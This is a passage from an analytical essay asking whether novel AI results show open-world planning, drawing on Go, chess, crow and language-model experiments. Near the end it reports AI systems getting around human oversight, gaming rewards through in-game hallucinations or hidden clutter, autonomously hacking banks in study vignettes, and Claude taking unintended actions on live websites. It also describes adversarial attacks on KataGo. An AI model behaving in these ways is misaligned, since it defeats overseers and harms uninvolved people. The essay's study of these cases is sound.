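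The results depend on which agents and devices the researchers allow. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the path was about a trillion times more probable for a device than for an agent. They then allowed agents to change goals occasionally, and the path became about 700 trillion times more probable for an agent. For this reason, they call the probabilities subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that such measures describe how well a formal model fits a system also applies here.

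Orseau and colleagues say AlphaGo's policy network is easier to describe as an agent, even when it plays without search. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. That is a good reason to call the network an agent within Go. But their method compares pursuing a goal with reacting, and every goal in their test lies inside the grid. A narrow search can be an agent in this sense, so a test for open-world planning would need different hypotheses.

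### What the published results leave out

Companies and researchers announce their best results, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose a narrow search has a 1% chance of a striking result on each attempt and a planner has a 1.2% chance. If an observer picks one attempt in advance and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 in favor of the planner. If the developers instead make 500 attempts and announce only that the system has found something striking, the chance of at least one success is 99.3% for the narrow search and 99.8% for the planner. The ratio falls to about 1.004, so the announcement provides almost no evidence of planning, however remarkable the result.

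The announcement would be more informative if it included the number of attempts, the failures, and a list of problems that the developers had chosen before they started. Without this information, the system seems to produce brilliant ideas on every attempt.

People may also supply some of the judgement. Boden describes programs that make random changes to coloured images and let a person choose the most attractive ones to breed from. Boden explains that the changes are easy to automate, but that aesthetic values are hard to state clearly enough for a program to apply. Someone who sees only the finished images could easily credit the program with the person's taste.

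Surprising outputs can get selective attention even when every output is public. Anyone could watch all of AlphaGo's moves in its match with Lee, but move 37 became famous and the pointless threats of game 4 did not. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) warn in *Leveling the Playing Field* that researchers and the media are liable to exaggerate results in games. Their example is a magazine article about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The article dismissed the computer's play in the first game as mere calculation but found brilliance and creativity in the same machine's win in the second.

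Canaan and colleagues also repeat an exaggeration. They put the odds of moves 37 and 78 at close to one in ten million, a thousandth of DeepMind's figure. That would raise the surprise of each move from 13.3 bits to 23.3.

### Whether superhuman results need understanding

A system can go beyond all human knowledge of a subject without understanding it. The flip-graph walk had no information about what matrices are for, and the Sussex algorithm had none about radio. So even if understanding is a large part of agency, novel results don't always show understanding.

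The objection is much stronger where most changes ruin a result and no exact test can guide the search. Boden's example is the line in *Macbeth* about sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". The line works because knitting can mend a torn sleeve and sleep can mend a worried mind, and a writer has to know both facts to see the connection. A system that keeps producing apt comparisons on many subjects probably has considerable knowledge of them.

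Narrow programs can do without such knowledge by staying within a template. JAPE, a joke-writing program that Boden describes, combines a network of more than 30,000 units with rules for nine types of joke. One of its jokes is "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Producing it required information about spelling, sound and meaning, but not knowledge of what it is like to wait for a train.

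Even where the objection is right, it supports a conclusion about a system's knowledge, not its agency. AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol without representing a good deal about which Go positions are strong. But knowledge of a domain doesn't show that a system can set its own intermediate goals, or find new kinds of action, outside that domain.

### Whether this is a double standard

If human invention is also a kind of search, it may seem unfair to discount a machine's inventions because a search produced them. Domingos said in 2016 that people are creative because of a "massive parallel search learning process" in their brains, and Boden insists that human creativity isn't magic.

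This is a good objection to Kaplan's way of dismissing AlphaGo. Showing that a process is mechanical doesn't rule out that it can be creative or plan. Anyone who thinks it does needs to explain what human brains do differently.

The argument from likelihood ratios applies the same rule to people as to AI systems. Lee's move 78 was as improbable as AlphaGo's move 37, and it was no evidence that he could plan outside Go either. People already knew that he could from the rest of his life, so the starting probability was very different for him than for AlphaGo. If an anonymous online account had played either move, spectators could not have told from the move whether the player was a person or a program.

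Carchidi also writes about a double standard, but in a different sense. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, Carchidi argues that people study the human mind less scientifically than they study the rest of nature. They therefore readily see human qualities in AlphaGo and overlook what is distinctive about human intelligence, such as the ability to use language to express new thoughts that fit a situation but aren't caused by it.

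AlphaGo compared future lines of play and chose between them, so Carchidi's conclusion that it did not strategise at all seems too strong. Carchidi's evidence that AlphaGo's abilities were narrow is more convincing. A person without a Go set can draw a board and play with pebbles, which AlphaGo could not have done.

### Novelty in many unrelated domains

A better objection is that novel results from many unrelated domains can together be stronger evidence of agency. This is correct, because designers who fit a search to one domain have done little to prepare it for another. If a single system produced new results in Go, chemistry and contract law, it would soon be hard to argue that the system was only running a narrow search.

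The results must come from the same trained system. AlphaZero needed separate training for each of its three games, so its successes show the breadth of its training method more than that of any one trained system.

Breadth also makes a third hypothesis important. A system might solve problems in many domains when people state the problem, supply the tools and check the answer, but plan poorly when nobody does. The next example includes this hypothesis and again uses invented numbers. In it, we observe that one system has produced novel results in three unrelated domains.

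| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the observation | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow search | 60% | 0.003 | 1.5% |
| Broad problem-solver | 30% | 0.3 | 73.9% |
| Open-world planner | 10% | 0.3 | 24.6% |

The probability of an open-world planner more than doubles, so breadth is clearly evidence for one. But the broad problem-solver gains most of the probability that the narrow search loses, and it remains three times as likely as the planner. Adding more domains would not change that ratio if both kinds of system were equally good at problems people had defined for them. The ratio would change if the system had to identify the problem itself.

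## Why surprising behaviour looks intentional to people

A novel result can have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and still leave people with a strong impression that a mind produced it. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) proposes that people attribute minds to things partly to make unpredictable behaviour understandable. People know a lot about human beliefs and desires, and can easily apply that knowledge to a machine whose workings they don't know. Psychologists call the need to understand, predict and control one's surroundings effectance motivation. If the proposal is right, anything that strengthens this need should also increase anthropomorphism, the attribution of humanlike mental states to nonhuman things.

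Older experiments suggest the same thing. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving, and most viewers described the shapes as characters with motives. Heider later wrote that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" to anyone who sees only movements, and that motives give it a structure. In 2003 Barrett and Johnson found that people who could not control some moving marbles used more intentional language about them than people who could. Waytz and colleagues point out, however, that the people without control may simply have had more to say.

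### Computers, gadgets and robots

Waytz and colleagues began by asking 49 students how often their computer went wrong and how much it seemed to have "a mind of its own". They asked another 63 how much theirs behaved as if it had beliefs and desires. In both groups, students whose computers went wrong more often tended to give higher ratings, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. The faults may not have caused the higher ratings. People who know little about computers might have more trouble with them and also be more likely to describe them this way.

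The next four studies were experiments. The ratings in the table are averages over questions about things like intentions, consciousness and free will, except for the ratings given in the brain scanner, where the only question was about having a mind of its own. A rating of 1 means "not at all".

| What people judged | People | Comparison | Average rating of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of gadgets | 32 | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.02 or 1.69, out of 7 |
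| Gadgets, in a brain scanner | 23 | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.73 or 1.58, out of 5 |
| A robot that answered questions | 55 | 50% yes, 80% yes or 80% no | 1.87, 1.57 or 1.26, out of 5 |
| A robot in videos | 63 | Paid to predict it, or only watching | 2.20 or 1.65, out of 7 |

One of the gadgets was Clocky, an alarm clock that moves. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read the unpredictable version, in which Clocky would do one or the other. Participants attributed more mind to the unpredictable gadgets but found them less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't just rating gadgets they liked more highly. They also didn't seem to be thinking of people as unpredictable. When Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose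 predictable movement.

However, the descriptions varied control as well as predictability. An owner who can program Clocky both knows what it will do and controls it, so the higher ratings might come from a lack of control rather than from unpredictability. The distinction matters less for AlphaGo, because Lee could neither predict nor control it.

Waytz and colleagues used brain scans to check whether people were speaking only metaphorically. Only one area, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring anterior cingulate, was significantly more active for unpredictable gadgets. These regions are involved in thinking about other people's minds. Areas that usually respond to lifelike movement, or to unpredictability itself, showed no such difference. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the brain also helps process rewards and prediction errors, so they looked at which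 other areas became active along with it. They found a network that other researchers have linked to thinking about minds. This makes their interpretation more plausible, though a scan can't show what somebody was thinking.

In the study most relevant to AI, visitors to a Chicago museum put ten of their own yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. Whatever they asked, the program answered yes or no at random, in a proportion that differed between versions. Visitors attributed the most mind to the version that answered yes and no equally often, although its rating differed significantly only from that of the version that mostly answered no. Their ratings therefore varied with the mix of random answers, which had no connection with whether Asimo had a mind.

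Every participant saw the robot behave the same way in the videos. Each clip stopped before the end of an action, such as putting away dishes, and some participants earned a dollar for each correct prediction of what came next. These participants attributed more mind to the robot. They also rated it somewhat higher on qualities unrelated to having a mind, mainly efficiency. The second increase was not statistically significant, but it was also not significantly smaller than the first, so the task may have made their ratings more generous in general.

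Waytz and colleagues then tested the other half of their proposal, that attributing a mind satisfies the need to understand. They showed 42 people videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes like Heider and Simmel's. Each person described two of the four as if they had minds and the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. People felt that they understood and could predict the two they had described as having minds better than the other two, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers did not test whether people's predictions were actually more accurate. Attributing a mind to something can apparently make people feel less confused about it without giving them any new knowledge.

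The people who watched move 37 were watching an unpredictable opponent and had good reasons to want to predict it. But the ratings in these studies are low, often around 2 on a scale that goes up to 7, and none of the experiments involved a surprising success. They suggest that unpredictability makes people modestly more likely to see a mind. Lee's remark that AlphaGo was creative probably had much more to do with the quality of the move.

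If surprise helps to cause the impression of a mind, even modestly, that impression adds little evidence beyond the surprise itself. When a hundred spectators all sense a purpose behind the same odd move, their reports are much closer to one observation than to a hundred.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

A well-known chess story seems to show this mistake. In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played a six-game rematch against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Near the end of game 1, Deep Blue was losing when a bug made it play a strange rook move that lost at once. In the popular version, Kasparov took the move as a sign that the machine could calculate further ahead than any human, and never recovered his confidence.

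There is good evidence for the bug. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, described it in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). Deep Blue had been evaluating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second to one that Campbell calls random. In the book *Behind Deep Blue*, Feng-hsiung Hsu, another engineer, also blames a bug. Passages quoted in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum discussion with the chess programmer Hyatt, link it to how the program managed its time. The same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match. Hsu's colleague Joe fixed it the night after game 1.

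Kasparov's supposed reaction is much less certain. The claim comes from the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that Kasparov thought the move "must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted in Boyd, 2015). Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, quotes a catchier version, in which the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Campbell has a similar theory but told Foo, "I don't know if this is true or not".

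Kasparov denies this through his aide Mig Greengard, who told Foo that the move had no effect on him. Collins (2017), in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, reports that Kasparov says in his own book that he dismissed the move as one of the inexplicable things computers do when they are losing. If that is true, his interpretation was almost exactly right. He might prefer to remember it that way, but nobody else can say what he thought.

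Game 2 is a better example, because Kasparov and his aide agree that it hurt him. Deep Blue passed up a queen move that seemed to win material and played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov very little counterplay. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov as writing after the match that the machine was "showing a very human sense of danger".

Deep Blue's log, part of which Hyatt reproduces, contains a simpler explanation. The program rated the queen move highest until a deeper search lowered that move's score from 55 to 32. The bishop move scored 37, so the program played it. Hyatt's own program made the same switch in about half a minute on newer but still fairly old hardware.

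Kasparov later resigned in a position he could have drawn, losing half a point. Learning that he had missed a draw appeared to shake his confidence for the rest of the match, according to a University of Alberta account (1997). According to Greengard, Kasparov would have tried the drawing line against a human, who might have miscalculated, but he overestimated the machine and assumed there was "no way the computer would allow that".

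Kasparov also suspected that IBM had cheated, which would have meant that a person really was behind the moves. The move that aroused this suspicion, a bishop move in game 2, came from an ordinary search that had looked a little further ahead. TIME later confused the two games and suggested that this move may have been the glitch, but the bug occurred in game 1.

Different audiences can also see the same machine differently. When AlphaGo played Lee in 2016, the Chinese press was more likely than the American press to present it as non-threatening, perhaps because the two countries differ in culture and in how they understand Go. AlphaGo's moves were the same in both countries, so the contrast must come from the writers and their readers. But the contrast is about whether AlphaGo seemed threatening, which is a separate question from whether it seemed to have a mind.

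### Predicting a program by what it wants

The best defence of attributing goals to machines is Dennett's view that doing so is justified when it helps predict what they do. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict a machine's behaviour. People taking the physical stance use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Those taking the design stance use what it is built to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. Those taking the intentional stance consider what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do.

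Assuming that AlphaGo wants to win helps people predict its play during a game. Nobody at the board could work out its next move from the state of its processors or from millions of learned weights, but someone who makes this assumption and knows Go can predict that it will answer a serious threat, save a valuable group of stones and take a decisive capture. The assumption would even have helped with move 37. A spectator who relied on it couldn't have predicted the move, but would have guessed that the strange stone was going to be useful, which was a better guess than that AlphaGo had blundered.

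The same bet fails when the program has a fault. Anyone who made it about Deep Blue's rook move in game 1 would have looked for a purpose that wasn't there. A bug caused the move, and explaining it requires the design stance, because reasoning about Deep Blue's goals would not have revealed the bug. AlphaGo's pointless threats in game 4 against Lee are similar. They look baffling to someone who treats AlphaGo as a player who wants to win, but much less so to someone who knows how rollouts work.

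Predictions fail more completely outside the game. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell says that if the way a pawn moves changed very slightly, a human grandmaster would adapt, but Deep Blue "wouldn't even work any more" until someone reprogrammed it. The interviewer recalls Hsu's example of a building on fire, in which all the people run out and Deep Blue keeps calculating. Campbell describes his favourite cartoon, in which Deep Blue is thinking about chess pieces while Kasparov imagines pulling out the plug.

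If Deep Blue wanted to win in the sense that a person does, it would have tried to keep its power supply, since it couldn't win without power. It didn't try, because, like AlphaGo, it had no information about anything outside its game.

People may also attribute the designers' intentions to the machine. Campbell says the team considered having Deep Blue play every move within five or ten seconds, so that Kasparov could never leave the board to rest. They thought the pressure on him would more than make up for the weaker play, but they were too nervous to try it. Spectators would probably have thought the machine was trying to intimidate Kasparov, when the intention would have been the team's.

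Dennett could accept all of this, because the intentional stance is only as good as its predictions. The stance therefore justifies saying that AlphaGo wants to win, as a statement about what it does on a Go board, but it doesn't support predictions about rented computers, power supplies or anything else outside the game, where nobody had shown that the stance works. One way to test it in a new setting is to write down, before the system acts, what it should do if it has the supposed goal, then compare the accuracy of that prediction with one based on how the system was designed. The people who felt that they understood Clocky better had not taken any such test.

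### Who gets the blame

A mistaken attribution of agency can change whom people hold responsible. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the basic version, a user asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the accounts. Fifty people rated how much each party had caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for the user.

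Carro and Lagnado then varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown tells the AI to hack the bank. In another, he only mentions that he would like to fund a political campaign, and the AI develops its own goal of gaining influence and hacks the bank to get money for it. More than 50 people read each version.

| What the AI chose | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
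| Neither the goal nor the means | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

The AI does the hacking in every version, but its blame rises by more than half when it chooses the means. The fall in Brown's blame is harder to interpret, because he orders a crime in the first version but not in the others.

The last two rows are almost identical. Participants blamed an AI that pursued a user's goal in its own way about as much as one that had adopted its own goal. This distinction is central to whether a surprising output reveals an independent agent, but it had no measurable effect on blame. If people react the same way outside such stories, they could blame a program that finds an unexpected route to its designers' objective as much as one that sets its own objective.

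However, people blamed the AI less than a human for following the same order. When an AI followed an explicit order to hack the bank, its blame averaged 47. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the order and a human followed it, the human's blame was 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse.

How a story divides up the AI also affected participants' ratings. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the version where Brown asks only for money, his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although he had done nothing different. Participants could have given everyone a high score, so adding a part did not force them to lower his.

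Adding the developer to the story had a similar effect on ratings of Brown but left ratings of the AI largely unchanged. When the developer had skipped security tests, participants saw the company as about as much a cause of the losses as the AI that did the hacking. This is evidence against the fear that people will stop holding any human responsible once they see an AI as autonomous. At least in these stories, blame shifted away from the user much more readily than from the company.

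All of these results come from fictional cases in which participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so they did not have to work out how much agency it had. The experiments therefore measure the effects of attributing agency, while those by Waytz and colleagues measure one of its causes. Neither set of experiments tested whether a surprising output leads people to attribute agency and, as a result, reach a different verdict. Carro and Lagnado note that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. In a real case, someone would have to establish what the user asked for, what the developers had built and tested, and what the system found for itself, but a news report that the AI "took the initiative" would suggest an answer before anyone had investigated.

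## Behaviour that is stronger evidence of open-world planning

Halina describes the precautions that psychologists take before crediting an animal with a plan. They choose a problem that the animal is unlikely to have met in everyday life, and they don't let it practise. They pay most attention to the first trial, because success after many attempts may come from trial and error. They also check whether the species has a natural routine that would solve the problem, and test what the animal understands about the objects in it.

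### The control that Betty's experiment lacked

Betty, the crow that bent a straight wire into a hook, seemed to meet most of these standards. She had no experience of wire, and *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that children up to the age of five failed the task and that most children succeeded only at about eight. In 2002 biologists knew that wild New Caledonian crows, Betty's species, carve hooks from forked twigs. Nobody had described them bending a tool, so Betty's bending looked like an invention.

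*Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten bent the shafts. Most held the stem down with a foot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Stems spring back, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape they end up in. The same force bends soft wire sharply. Betty had lived in the wild as a young bird and may have brought the habit with her.

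Rutz and colleagues point out that a simple control would have helped, such as a task in which the wire did not need bending. A crow that bends tools by routine would probably bend the wire anyway, while a crow that bends them for a purpose would leave it straight. Without this control, the experiment can't distinguish routine bending from purposeful bending. Rutz and colleagues don't rule out that Betty had some understanding of the task. In a later study she bent straight aluminium strips and partly straightened U-shaped ones, though she developed her techniques over many trials.

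An AI system's training corresponds to an animal's natural repertoire. A problem may look unfamiliar to the people who set it even if the system has practised thousands like it, and often only the developers can check whether it has.

### Crows that planned with the next step out of sight

Better controls have since produced good evidence that some of these crows do plan. In the experiments, crows use one tool to get another. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, warn that several mechanisms other than planning could produce this behaviour. For instance, a crow that can see everything at once may just react to each object in turn.

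In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) therefore used a wooden screen so that a crow at one stage of a problem could not see the others. In one task, a crow had to carry a short stick to a tube, use it to pull out a stone, and drop the stone onto a platform that released some meat. Another compartment held a second stick that was no use for this. Eight of the 11 crows that began with this task learned to get at least 16 of 20 trials right. In the second season, a trial counted as wrong if a crow carried its tool to a piece of apparatus, looked, and moved on, so the bird had to decide before it set off.

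Gruber and colleagues also included a kind of control that Betty's experiment lacked. On some trials the crow started with a stone and could take it straight to the platform. A bird that had only learned to fetch a second tool would have wasted the stone on one of the other compartments. Four of eight crows learned to solve these trials when they were mixed in with the longer ones.

Three of the four crows then tried a new version of the task, in which they had to remember where each apparatus was instead of where each tool was. They got 18, 17 and 16 of their first 20 trials right. A crow choosing at random between two places would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. None of them did as well within 20 trials when the task began with a stone instead of a stick.

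Gruber and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead with tools. It is strong evidence of planning with familiar equipment. But the crows had needed a lot of training, averaging about 31 errors each in one stage alone, and people had chosen every tool and apparatus. The results are weaker evidence of what a crow would do in a situation nobody had prepared it for.

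### Five signals and their mimics

The same approach works for AI systems. A signal is useful if an open-world planner would be much more likely than a narrow search to produce it, and if investigators can rule out other explanations for it.

| Signal | What a narrow search would do | What an open-world planner would do | What could mimic it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after the goal changes | Pursue the old goal until people reprogram or retrain it | Use what it already knows to pursue the new goal | Training that covered both goals |
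| Success after the rules or environment change | Fail where its simulator or training no longer fits | Detect the change, work out the new rule and adjust | A change too small to upset the old behaviour |
| Useful intermediate goals nobody supplied | Reach them only by following its built-in steps or score | Adopt them when they help and drop them when they don't | A habit that happens to suit the task |
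| Actions outside the expected set | Stay within the designers' list of actions | Find a new kind of action because of where it leads | Trial and error that hits on a loophole |
| Recovery from obstacles over a long task | Repeat the failed step or stop | Find out what went wrong and take another route | A retry rule that people wrote |

### A new goal in the same world

A system that succeeds at one goal may have learned a sequence of actions that leads there, but that sequence is no longer enough if the goal changes. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, crows saw an apparatus being set up and later chose an object to use with it. Three of the four crows changed their choice to suit the apparatus they had seen, so a fixed preference for one tool can't explain their success.

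Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *General agents contain world models*. An agent that does well at enough different multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning that its choices contain enough information to predict what its actions do. They measure competence with two quantities. The depth n is the largest number of steps, or subgoals, in the goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ is defined so that the agent's chance of reaching any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

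Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an experimenter can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.20 of the truth at a depth of 11, about 0.065 at a depth of 101, and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

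In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, the mouse on the icy floor ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. The experimenter tells it to go right 100 times and lets it aim for either at most k successes or more than k. The mouse's first move shows which goal it chose. A competent mouse aims for "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" at about k = 75. The experimenter can infer the 75% from this switching point without examining the mouse's brain.

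The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities do not change over time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the complete state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, and the estimate of P is less accurate.

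Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required. This matters in practice because the number of possible goals grows too quickly with depth for anyone to test an agent on all of them.

Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. An agent also doesn't have to learn about very rare events, since these hardly affect its success.

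A single novel output shows success at only one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Competence across many goals is therefore better evidence of a world model than a surprising output is. But the model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that could reach every multi-step goal on a Go board would have to contain a model of the board, but might not contain a model of anything else. The internet, unlike a Go board, is not finite in any useful sense, and its rules change. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model when choosing actions, which is a question for research on the agent's internal states.

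### New rules and strange opponents

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) around changes to the environment. Evaluators changed the world in which a system was working, without telling its developers how, and measured whether the system detected the change and how well it then performed. The usual argument about move 37 instead concerns something new that the system produced and people had to make sense of.

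In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, players are not told the rules. They have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. AlphaGo's search could not start on such a game because it needs a simulator. A high score is stronger evidence of open-world planning if the developers had never seen the games and had not written hints for them into the program. It is also stronger if the program took few actions, since a program that tries every button thousands of times may find the rules without much foresight. However, the designers of each game still decide what the controls are and hide a goal for the player to find.

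One well-documented failure in unfamiliar conditions happened in Go, with no change to the rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was using enough search to play well beyond the level of any human. Training the program took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

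The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of its games with ten million simulations a move, which would take over an hour on good home equipment.

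One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved program.

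In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against newly trained attackers. The table shows some of their results.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known ring positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice on known ring positions (earlier version) | Tempting the defender to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
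| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Some attacks grew much weaker when the defender searched more. The new attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of its games when the defender ran 4,096 simulations a move. The defences made the programs harder to beat, but none made them safe. The rings in these games look much alike to a person, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them. The programs could defend against the rings they were trained on but failed against slightly different ones.

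KataGo's network also doesn't change between games, so it can keep losing in the same way until its developers retrain it. A person who lost a large group like this would probably start to watch for rings within a few games. A program can therefore play at a superhuman level, and make moves that astonish professionals, without any general idea of what makes a group of stones safe.

KataGo still looks ahead in these games, but its evaluations of the positions are badly wrong, so the defeats do not show that it can't plan. People also have blind spots that good opponents exploit. The stronger evidence against open-world planning is that KataGo depends on people to identify and correct the problem.

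A drop in score after a rule change can also mislead. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary learned which actions to remove from programs trained through self-play. In Leduc, a very small version of poker, a normally trained program scored −0.58 under this restriction. After further training under the restriction, it scored −2.65, and a program trained from scratch with the final set of actions scored −2.71. More practice did not help, but the missing actions may have made a good score impossible. A fair test therefore compares a system's score with the best possible score under the new rules.

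### A key that opens nothing

An agent shows that it can set intermediate goals if it does something useless in itself in order to make something else possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a maze and had to reach a target square, one step at a time.

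In one maze, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to collect a key first. It reached the target in all 100 attempts. In another, the researchers removed the door but left the key, which is much like giving Betty a task that needed no hook. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. A third maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key 67% of the time.

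The model collected the key 100% of the time when it was needed and 17% of the time when it wasn't, which suggests that it mostly responds to the door. The 17% suggests that it also has some tendency to collect keys whether or not it needs them, perhaps because keys in stories and games usually matter. If Arghal and colleagues had tested only the maze with the door, they would have missed this tendency.

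The locked-door example is still weak evidence of intermediate goals that nobody supplied, because the instructions explained what keys and doors do. The model had to connect two facts it had just read. In a harder test, the model would have to discover that the door was locked and that something elsewhere could open it.

Arghal and colleagues also rotated and reflected the mazes, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the target. None of this changed the model's performance significantly, so the model had probably not just learned to favour certain directions. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more crowded with walls. This could mean that it pursued the target less consistently or was worse at finding the way.

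Everitt and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish lack of ability from lack of effort. As Rajcic and Søgaard explain, the method first measures what a model can do in controlled conditions, then calculates how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully. Suppose, for example, that a model chooses the right plan 90% of the time when asked only to choose, and carries out a given plan correctly 80% of the time. If the two are independent, it should succeed at the whole task about 72% of the time. If it succeeds only 45% of the time, it may not be using its full ability to pursue the goal.

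According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and is fairly consistent across tasks, which makes the measure useful for comparing models. But the calculation assumes that the researchers have measured every ability the larger task requires. Combining two skills may itself be a skill, and the shortfall in the example could occur because the model lacks it.

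The difficulty gets worse as tasks become more open. Arghal and colleagues showed their model the whole maze because language models, including the most advanced ones they tried, did badly when shown only part of it. These models often revisited parts of the maze. An observer could easily conclude that they were not pursuing the target, when they might only have failed to keep track of where they had been.

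### Actions that nobody had listed

Many surprising actions are ones the designers already knew were possible. Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2017, made much larger bets than the best players then considered sensible. The rules of poker allow such bets, so Libratus found an unexpected use for an expected action, as AlphaGo did with move 37. An unexpected action would be one that the designers did not know was possible or thought they had prevented.

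Dharna and colleagues collect several cases of this kind. In one, an AI system got around human oversight of a task that involved handling physical objects. In another, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game that made it appear to have succeeded.

Dharna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the difference between what designers want and what they reward. A cleaning robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter might put things in the wrong cupboards, and it would not need a plan to deceive anyone. If it once happened to push a cup out of sight and scored a point, training would make that action more common until the robot hid things reliably. Trial and error can find an action that nobody had foreseen, as the genetic algorithm at Sussex did when it found a radio receiver.

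An action that appears only after thousands of rewarded attempts is weak evidence of planning. An action is stronger evidence if the system has never been rewarded for anything similar, takes it the first time it becomes useful, and doesn't take it when it would achieve nothing. The collection by Dharna and colleagues can't show how common such actions are, because they chose the accounts for being surprising.

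In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. These actions bear more directly on open-world planning than a new proof does. When a model writes a proof, people have usually chosen the statement to prove, and the rules of logic determine whether each step is valid. A live website has no complete list of permitted actions. Its owners, not the people who set the model's task, decide what it contains, and the model's actions there can affect people uninvolved in the task.

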